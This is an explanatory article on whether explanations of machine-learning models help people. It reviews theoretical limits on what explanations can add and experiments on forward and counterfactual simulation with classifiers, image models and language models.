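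Under Theorem 2, when the person does see the output, an explanation derived only from g cannot improve her understanding of f or z beyond what the output has already given her. In an emulation task, she has nothing left to learn about the case. For discovery tasks, the proof relies on the fact that anyone who had the input and knew g could produce the explanation herself, so receiving it gives her no new evidence about the right answer. Chen and colleagues also assume that the output is the best answer the model can give, so a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow it.

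They conclude from this that complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either would alone, is impossible in a discovery task without some assumption about people's intuitions. "Intuitions" here include any knowledge or belief relevant to the task, right or wrong, such as a doctor's knowledge of where the prostate is or a judge's sense that older people tend not to reoffend. Ben made 86 correct decisions to the model's 80, so unless he was lucky, he must have known something about lending that the model's recommendations did not reflect.

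Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with that label, and so understand g better. But it does not know what basketball is, so it cannot tell whether the article is about sports or whether the model has made a mistake.

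A person reading the same explanation can ask whether "basketball" is relevant and whether it points towards the right label. Chen and colleagues think an explanation can help in a discovery task by letting people apply such intuitions. For example, a judge has some reason to suspect a model's prediction of reoffending if the model gives weight to the defendant's race or treats education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

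Intuition can also mislead people. A model trained to detect fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago", which most people would dismiss as irrelevant. The word was useful because the fake reviews came from writers paid to invent stays at Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A person who dismissed the word would distrust the model in the wrong cases and miss the chance to learn something new about fake reviews by working out why it helped.

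### How far Theorem 2 reaches

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes full knowledge of g, but nobody knows every response of a neural network. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result and state the idealisation explicitly. Their ideal decision-maker sees the features and the output, knows how both relate statistically to the truth, and always chooses the best action. An explanation calculated from the features and the output cannot help this person. Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people fall short of this ideal.

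An explanation might remedy some of the ways people fall short. Someone who struggles to extract the relevant information from a long application may find a ranked list of features easier to use. Another person may hold accurate beliefs but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation could help her judge how likely the output is to be correct. Theorem 2 limits what the best possible user could gain, but an explanation could still bring an ordinary user closer to that limit.

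Confidence scores, which Chen and colleagues list among the explanations in their table, show another gap. Suppose the bank's model gives 100% confidence to its rejections of applicants with incomes below 25, and 60% to its rejections of those with incomes from 25 up to 50. If both figures are accurate, then of every 25 applicants in the 60% group, 15 would default and 10 would repay.

Now suppose an officer has no idea who repays. Without the scores, she knows only that any given rejection has a 20% chance of being wrong. With them, she knows for each rejection whether that chance is zero or 40%. With or without the scores, her best guess is that each rejected applicant would default, and so that each rejection is correct. But if the bank has time to investigate half of its rejections, the scores let her pick those with the low score and find every error, whereas a random half would contain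 about half of the errors.

Whether this contradicts Theorem 2 depends on what counts as understanding z. If it means giving correct yes-or-no answers, the officer has gained nothing and there is no contradiction. If it includes knowing which outputs are more likely to be wrong, a score taken from the model has improved her understanding, because she did not already know the scores, as someone with complete knowledge of the model would have. Knowing them can also change what she ought to do. If a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, it should refuse an applicant who has a 60% chance of repaying and accept one who has a 95% chance.

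Even the alien could use such a score to pick out articles for someone else to check, if it knew the score was accurate. Establishing that requires comparing the model's outputs with correct answers, which provide information about f. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that a person who knows nothing about the task or the model needs information directly related to the truth, such as the probability that the output is correct.

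Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores with 72 online participants, who judged from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Those who saw scores relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. However, the scores did not make final decisions more accurate. Participants were also weaker on the cases where the model was unsure, so knowing that an output was doubtful did not give them a better answer. In a second experiment, nine people saw the feature charts instead. The charts affected neither their reliance nor their accuracy, but nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

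People do not always use AI confidence scores well. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low scores reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis take longer, while high scores slightly reduced performance. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

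Explanations can also raise people's accuracy without teaching them anything about f or z. Lai and Tan (2019) tested explanations on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that highlighting the words that influenced the model's output raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so the 7-point gain must have had another source. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the explanations in this experiment made people more willing to accept the model's outputs, whether or not they were correct. Because the model was so much more accurate than its users, accepting its outputs more often was enough to improve their decisions.

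A failure to improve is equally hard to interpret. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer and did not change significantly when they then saw an explanation. The ceiling described in Theorem 2 does not explain the lack of further improvement, because participants were well below it. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and could have been much more accurate by following it more often.

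### Learning over many cases

Theorem 2 is about a single case, but most people who work with a model see many. Suppose a new officer believes that applicants repay only from 70 upwards, which makes him right about 70% of them. Over some weeks, he learns from explanations that the model's cut-off is 50. If he adopts it as his own, he will be right 90% of the time, even on days when the model is unavailable. But like Dana, he now has the model's errors as well as its successes. Discussing long-term learning in an appendix, Chen and colleagues make the general point that people without intuitions of their own cannot understand f and z beyond what the model provides.

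In emulation tasks too, explanations can be more useful across many cases than for a single one. A developer can see for herself that an article is under the wrong topic, but she still needs to know how far the problem extends. An explanation that identifies the words responsible may help her anticipate which other articles the model will get wrong. Better knowledge of g then gives her better knowledge of z, because she can determine f herself.

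The theorem is also restricted to explanations that come from g alone. Chen and colleagues recommend including information about f and z in explanations, for example by reporting that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. *ComplLLM* (2026) takes a similar approach with a language model trained to point out evidence that a decision-maker has not used. This improved participants' accuracy, while direct predictions from a strong model did not.

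Similar past cases may work in the same way if they include their true outcomes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud as they used two types of explanation. Feature-based explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people achieve complementary performance. The study attributes the difference to participants' intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limitations. Under the corollary, such intuitions are necessary.

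### An experiment on intuition

Chen and colleagues ran their own experiment with 242 adults in the United States. Each participant saw eight profiles and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of a model's prediction and an explanation that named one feature as important. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves instead of using a working model, so they could control how well these matched people's intuitions.

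The 136 participants in the regular group saw each person's education and age. Before they started, they answered questions about what determines income, and 70 of them held both intuitions the researchers had assumed, that income rises with education and age and that education matters more. The other 106 participants saw the same facts as numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B", so they had little intuition to draw on.

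The group with anonymous features agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% in the regular group. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to follow the model. The size and even the direction of this gap depend on the design, because half of the predictions contradicted the intuitions participants were assumed to have. When the predictions matched those intuitions, the 70 participants who held them agreed about 87% of the time, more often than the group with anonymous features did overall. Only the regular group answered the questions about income beforehand, which may also have made them more willing to disagree.

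Every profile described either someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had only been to middle school. A person with the assumed intuitions would expect the graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The table gives the results for the 70 participants who had those intuitions.

| Prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement with the model |
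|---|---|---|
| Matches intuition | Education | 90.71% |
| Matches intuition | Age | 83.57% |
| Contradicts intuition | Education | 22.14% |
| Contradicts intuition | Age | 25.00% |

Agreement fell steeply when the prediction contradicted intuition, but Chen and colleagues note that this would have happened even if participants had ignored the explanations. The fair test of the explanations is to compare the top two rows, where the predictions are identical. Naming education instead of age raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

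Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not directly support their theorems. They measured agreement with invented predictions, so they could not test whether explanations helped anyone recognise an error. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction when the explanation gave the reason they would have given themselves. This tendency would improve real decisions only if a model were more often right when its reasons matched people's intuitions.

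## How do experiments test whether people can predict a model?

Chen and colleagues invented the predictions in their income experiment, so participants' answers could not show whether anyone knew how a model behaves. To test that, a researcher has to hide a real model's outputs and ask people to predict them. The two standard procedures are forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. Each gives a percentage score, but people can score highly without knowing anything about the model.

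### Forward simulation

A forward simulation experiment usually starts with a learning phase, in which participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs. Some participants also see explanations. In the test phase, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual outputs.

A participant's prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, therefore records separately whether participants picked the model's answer and whether they picked the true one.

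Experiments differ in whether participants can see an explanation during the test phase. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that they should, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines forward simulation this way. But many explanations reveal the answer, as Zhang and colleagues' coloured bars did. LIME, which imitates the model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, includes an estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore showed explanations only in the learning phase of their forward test.

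### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. For example, they might see that the model classified a film review as positive, then predict whether it would still do so after a few words were changed. Participants who receive explanations see one only for the original output.

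Hase and Bansal asked people for predictions because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than the edits Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed asking for. Hase and Bansal knew of no earlier experiment that had measured counterfactual simulation for a machine-learning model.

This procedure relies less on participants' memory, since the relevant example is on the screen. But if most edits leave the output unchanged, participants can score well by always repeating the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore chose edits so that half changed the output.

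### What people can score without knowing the model

Suppose Cora, the loan officer who works alone, knew nothing about the bank's model. In a forward simulation test, she could still give her own decisions as her forecasts, and these often match the model's.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy on the task. When there are two possible answers, the person and the model agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected rate of agreement is

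ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

If Cora is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, her answers would match the model's in 62% of cases by chance. She predicted the model's answers correctly 90% of the time, which is good evidence that she knew something about the model. The same score would mean much less on an easier task. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 95%, they agree in 86% of cases even if the person knows nothing about the model.

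*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to calculate how often people and image classifiers would both be right or both be wrong on the same pictures by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and agree in 90.5% of cases.

The formula can also be written as

½ + 2(a − ½)(h − ½).

The score falls to 50% if either *a* or *h* is one half. A researcher can therefore remove the advantage of guessing the truth by choosing test items on which the model is wrong half the time. The person who is right 95% of the time then matches the model in only 50% of cases. The researcher can instead choose a task on which people do no better than chance.

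A person's errors and a model's are not always independent, because both may misclassify a blurred photograph. If the person is right on 95% of items and the model on 90%, they could agree on 85% to 95% of items, depending on how many errors they share. If the model is instead wrong on half the items, the range is 45% to 55%.

Another solution is to keep the natural mix of items and correct the score afterwards. Geirhos and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and a participant anticipates 4 of them but also expects one error that doesn't happen. Her predictions match the model's answers in 93 cases and the correct answers in 95. With the model 90% accurate and her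 predictions 95% accurate, they would agree in 86% of cases by chance, so her kappa is only 0.5.

People tend to predict that a model will give the answer they would give themselves. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) showed participants a photograph and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and asked which one an image classifier had chosen. The 76 participants who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the classifier's correct outputs but only 33% of its errors. Another 66 participants, who also saw example photographs and maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier, predicted 79% of the correct outputs and 44% of the errors.

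Whether these explanations helped overall depends on the mix of test items. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the items, and participants' accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. If the classifier had been right on 90% of the items and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 75%. The explanations made people more likely to expect an error, which raises overall accuracy only if the classifier is right on fewer than about 64% of the items.

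### Comparing five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first simulation tests to combine four controls:

- Participants never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict.
- Participants made predictions both before and after they saw explanations, so each person provided a baseline.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs, with equal numbers of each type of correct and incorrect output.
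- Participants had to answer every item. If they could have skipped some, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would have looked better than it was.

One dataset consisted of short extracts from film reviews, which a neural network classed as positive or negative. The other consisted of census records, from which a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The first network was right 81% of the time and the second 83%.

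Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with a weight for each. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that eventually changed the output. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a set of typical ones and the features that made it similar. A composite explanation combined all four.

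The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they also made each prediction twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

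The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each response appears twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
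| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the census model, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. The true effect could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from about 1 to 18 for prototypes. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of 20 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold, and two did.

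The intervals are wide because the 2,166 responses came from only 39 test sessions, about four for each of the ten combinations of dataset and explanation. Most of the other results are therefore inconclusive. For example, the composite explanation could have raised accuracy on text by 15 points or lowered it by 7. The prototype method is also a neural network itself, so people in that group were predicting a different model from the people who saw LIME.

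One test item shows how an explanation can fail. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classed an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule for the original was that the output would stay positive as long as the sentence contained "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no basis for predicting the new output. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations. No reviewer would write the edited sentence, either. Hase and Bansal defend such items by arguing that a model will respond to odd inputs in some way, and they wanted to test knowledge of all its behaviour.

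Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. The composite explanation was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions. Ratings also did not predict success on individual items. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A modest relationship is possible, but these ratings would be a poor substitute for a prediction test.

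### Editing instead of predicting

The weak results on text could mean that people learned nothing from the explanations, or that the test didn't measure what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues investigated this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), with 173 participants and classifiers that detected fake hotel reviews. Participants predicted the output for each review and then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its output, without changing the experience that the review described. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. This task is close to the counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed.

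No explanation clearly improved predictions. Average accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group, even for a simple linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word. People can identify fake reviews about 60% of the time, and the more complex classifier, based on the language model BERT, was right 90% of the time. By the guessing formula, someone who only tried to spot fake reviews would match BERT's answer about 58% of the time if BERT made its usual share of errors on the test reviews. Participants without explanations scored 57%.

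One kind of explanation did help participants edit reviews to change BERT's output. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group its word weights, along with the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer. When these participants later edited reviews without any explanations, they reversed BERT's output for 32% of them, compared with 12% for participants who had never seen explanations. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate at predicting outputs. Someone may know that certain words make a review look fake to the classifier without knowing how all the words in a review add up. A prediction test does not measure that partial knowledge, which is enough for the kind of change April wanted to make to her job application.

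### Predicting image classifiers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger forward simulation experiment, with 1,150 online participants. They criticised Hase and Bansal for showing people the true answers in the learning phase, which could distract them from the model's behaviour. They also objected that everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so improvement from practice could have been mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

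Colin and colleagues therefore put different people in each condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Most participants saw explanations while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests. Participants could look back at the five studied images, so they did not have to memorise them.

Colin and colleagues measure success with a score called Utility, which is the average accuracy of people who learned with explanations divided by that of people who learned without them. A score of 1.20 means explanations made people 20% more accurate. One group saw dummy maps, which highlighted the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye, regardless of which parts the model had used. If having something extra to look at made people concentrate harder, this group would improve too.

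The experiment used three pairs of classes, chosen for different purposes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A good explanation would reveal this bias. The model was wrong on half of the images.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Their shapes are too similar for a layperson to tell them apart, so participants had to discover what the model used, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. Colin and colleagues did not balance the model's errors here, because they expected participants to have little knowledge of their own to fall back on.
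- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** These photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection widely used in computer vision. The model often confused the two species and was wrong on half of the images, so a good explanation would show why it failed.

All six real explanations were feature attributions, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. An asterisk shows a significant improvement over no explanation.

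| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Utility of dummy maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, which produces broad patches of colour, raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%. Saliency maps, which mark individual pixels, helped little on those images but were among the best methods on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels make it hard to see that a model is using the whole background, but work well for showing fine details such as veins.

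Scores for different datasets are not directly comparable because Utility is a ratio. Perfect predictions would give a score of 1.62 on huskies and wolves but only 1.33 on leaves, where people already did well without explanations.

None of the methods helped people predict the model on the fox images. Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox explanations were less faithful to the model or more complicated than the others, and neither difference accounted for the failure. The results fit better with how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map may show that the model used the ears, but if both species have similar ears, people still don't know what about the ears mattered. This account is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the foxes differ from the others in more than appearance. There may be no simple rule, like "snow means wolf", for people to learn.

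Later work casts some doubt on the idea that it is enough for people to know *what* the model used as well as *where* it was. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced a method that collects image fragments that a network responds to similarly and shows them to people as examples of a concept. In the same experimental design, the method achieved a Utility of 1.53 on huskies and wolves, higher than any of the attribution methods. On foxes it scored 0.87, so people did worse than with no explanation.

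*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three scenarios with 465 participants, using otters and beavers in place of the leaves, which were no longer available. It also tested a new method, which checks that blurring a region switches off the internal feature that the region is supposed to explain. This method scored 1.25 on huskies and wolves, significantly better than no explanation, but it was not significantly better on the other two pairs. Again, no method beat the baseline on foxes.

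CRAFT scored only 0.89 on huskies and wolves this time. Geng and colleagues used different images and showed every method's concepts as boxes drawn on the picture, and either change might have affected the score. The test images probably also differed in difficulty, since people without explanations correctly predicted the fox model's output 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the original experiment. A method's Utility score may therefore not hold for other people, other images or other ways of presenting its explanations.

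### What a sound test requires

A test needs a baseline group that studies the same inputs and outputs without explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Before seeing any explanation, Hase and Bansal's participants predicted the census model's outputs with 71% accuracy on items where giving the true label each time would have scored about 50%. If the same people take the test twice, some should take it both times without explanations, to show how much they improve through practice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design for language models.

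The test items must be separate from the examples participants studied, or people can succeed by remembering outputs. But if participants have to remember every example, the test partly measures memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported struggling to retain what they had learned. Colin and colleagues solved this by leaving the examples on the screen. Arora and colleagues instead gave one test item after every two learning examples.

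The model should be wrong on about half of the items, unless people cannot do the task themselves. Users of a good model will rarely see so many errors, and participants who reasonably expect few will do badly unless they are told the error rate. Hase and Bansal told their participants and checked that they had understood. Reporting accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, as Yang and colleagues did, also helps because readers can then work out the result for any other error rate.

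Finally, explanations must not give away the answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a system could learn to explain every positive output with a full stop and every negative one with a comma. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every output without understanding the model. Explanations written by people also give answers away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) trained a language model to guess answers from such explanations, and estimated that about 85% of them in one dataset and 97% in another gave the answer away.

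That paper proposes measuring the benefit of explanations separately for items that leak the answer and items that don't, then averaging the two. *Evaluating Explanations* objects that the leaking items still count towards the result, so it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. Leaks can also be subtle. Yang and colleagues picked the example photographs for each test item by how well they would lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. Some of the improvement in their experiment may therefore have come from examples steering people towards the classifier's answer on that particular item, and this part would not carry over to new photographs.

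In forward simulation, hiding explanations during the test prevents them from revealing the answer. In counterfactual simulation, explanations can stay on the screen because participants already know the model's original output. An explanation can still reveal the answer if it describes the same edit that participants have to judge, as a decision boundary explanation might.

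## How well can people predict language models?

The classifiers in the experiments so far had only a few possible outputs, so even a participant who knew nothing about them was often right. A large language model asked to summarise a news article could write any of countless acceptable summaries, and nobody can predict exactly which one. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that people can at best narrow the possibilities, for instance to summaries that mention the opening ceremony of the Olympics. A small change to the request may also change the output unexpectedly. Even the same request can produce different outputs on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

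Language models are also hard to predict because people use them for many kinds of tasks. The bank's officers see only loan applications, so past cases are a fair guide to the next one. Someone who uses a language model may ask it to draft emails and answer medical questions, and has to judge from a few such tasks how it will do on others.

People can forecast what a language model will answer or whether its answer will be right. The first forecast requires knowledge of g, the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the second requires knowledge of z, the model's errors.

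### Testing explanations with follow-up questions

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary language. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to such free-form explanations. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the framework of f, g and z.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
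2. A language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and judge which answer to each follow-up these imply, if any.
4. The researchers put the follow-up questions to the model and compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

Precision is the share of follow-ups where the model's answer matched the one people inferred, counting only follow-ups for which they could infer an answer. Generality is the variety of those follow-ups, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs.

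Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The follow-ups ask whether sparrows, pigeons, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the four birds and nothing about bats, so the researchers drop the question about bats. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and pigeons and "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. All four answers are true, but anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted two of them wrongly. If the average similarity between pairs of the four questions is 0.7, generality is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

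An explanation can also mislead even when everything in it is reasonable. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

People sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this also settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed how the model approaches such questions. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically entailed one, using common sense to fill gaps. For example, an explanation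 that claims omnivores can use chopsticks entails that pigs can, because people know that pigs are omnivores.

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. There was no clear difference between having the model write its reasoning before the answer (a "chain of thought") and having it justify the answer afterwards (a "post-hoc" explanation). To check the method, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

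Annotators rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the explanation's precision (about 0.02). The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make the model any easier to predict.

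The 80% precision on this yes-or-no task is hard to judge because the experiment had no group that worked without explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, someone who knew the true answer 90% of the time but nothing about the model would match its answers in about 71% of cases, by the guessing formula. The 80% figure also covers only the follow-ups that the explanations settled, about 59% of the total. Because annotators judged what the explanations implied, the experiment measured the quality of the explanations more than anyone's understanding of the model.

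### From yes-or-no answers to written text

To apply the test to longer outputs, Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into small units of information. An explanation of a news summary might contain the units "key event" and "quotes". If a new article also has a key event and quotes, the reader should expect both in its summary. Precision is the share of expected units that appear in the model's output.

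They tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and on answers to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. Students checked whether each unit appeared.

| Task | Type of explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

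Medical advice may be harder to predict because one extra detail can change it completely. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a high-caffeine supplement if they mention that they have started one. The method may also explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour instead, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model the original explanation to follow.

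The good result for news is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had told the model to keep those explanations abstract, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The score also counts only the expected units, so a summary that contained all of them and a false sentence would still score 100%.

### People's predictions with and without explanations

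In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth added the missing baseline, which was how well people predict a model without seeing its explanation. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. They first saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up, and in a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation. In each phase they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, chose "yes" or "no", and wrote down their reasons. The instructions stressed that they should give the model's likely answer even if they thought it was wrong.

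The researchers suspected that the result would depend on how they changed the question, so they used seven methods. Three language models each wrote a set of follow-ups. The other four methods made a specific kind of edit:

- **Changing a premise.** The original asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asks the same about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of real pins.
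- **Adding context.** A question about whether an animal makes a good pet now mentions that the animal is a large wild tiger.
- **Replacing a word.** A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car.
- **Changing a quantity or degree.** "All birds" becomes "some birds".

The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, with 100 questions of each type.

| Type of follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
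|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity or degree | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Everyone also did the phase without explanations first, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look at the same questions. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy, which is too strong for these human results. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38.

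The type of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Across the full question set, models kept their answer for 60% to 65% of the follow-ups that added context, replaced a word or changed a quantity, and for about half of the other types. Someone who always predicted that the answer would stay the same would therefore be right about that often. People did better than this on the first group but had little or no advantage on the second. They scored below chance on changed premises, perhaps because they expected GPT-4 to reverse its answer whenever the premise was reversed.

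This habit of predicting the first answer again is a form of anchoring. Hong and Roth measured it only in language models standing in for people. After reading GPT-4's explanation, these models were less likely to predict its first answer again. The drop was largest, at 20 to 30 percentage points, when the first answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. For the four kinds of edit, the change when the first answer was wrong ranged from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 15.

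The only evidence that the human volunteers anchored is in their written reasons. Some reused the first answer as their prediction when the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase, and they were usually right. The instructions had suggested doing this, so the experiment does not show how often people would do it unprompted.

The written reasons also show that explanations helped people when they contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

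### Which kinds of explanation help

Researchers can explain a language model's output with the model's own account or with feature attributions put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about short passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini, another language model, was given a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

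| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
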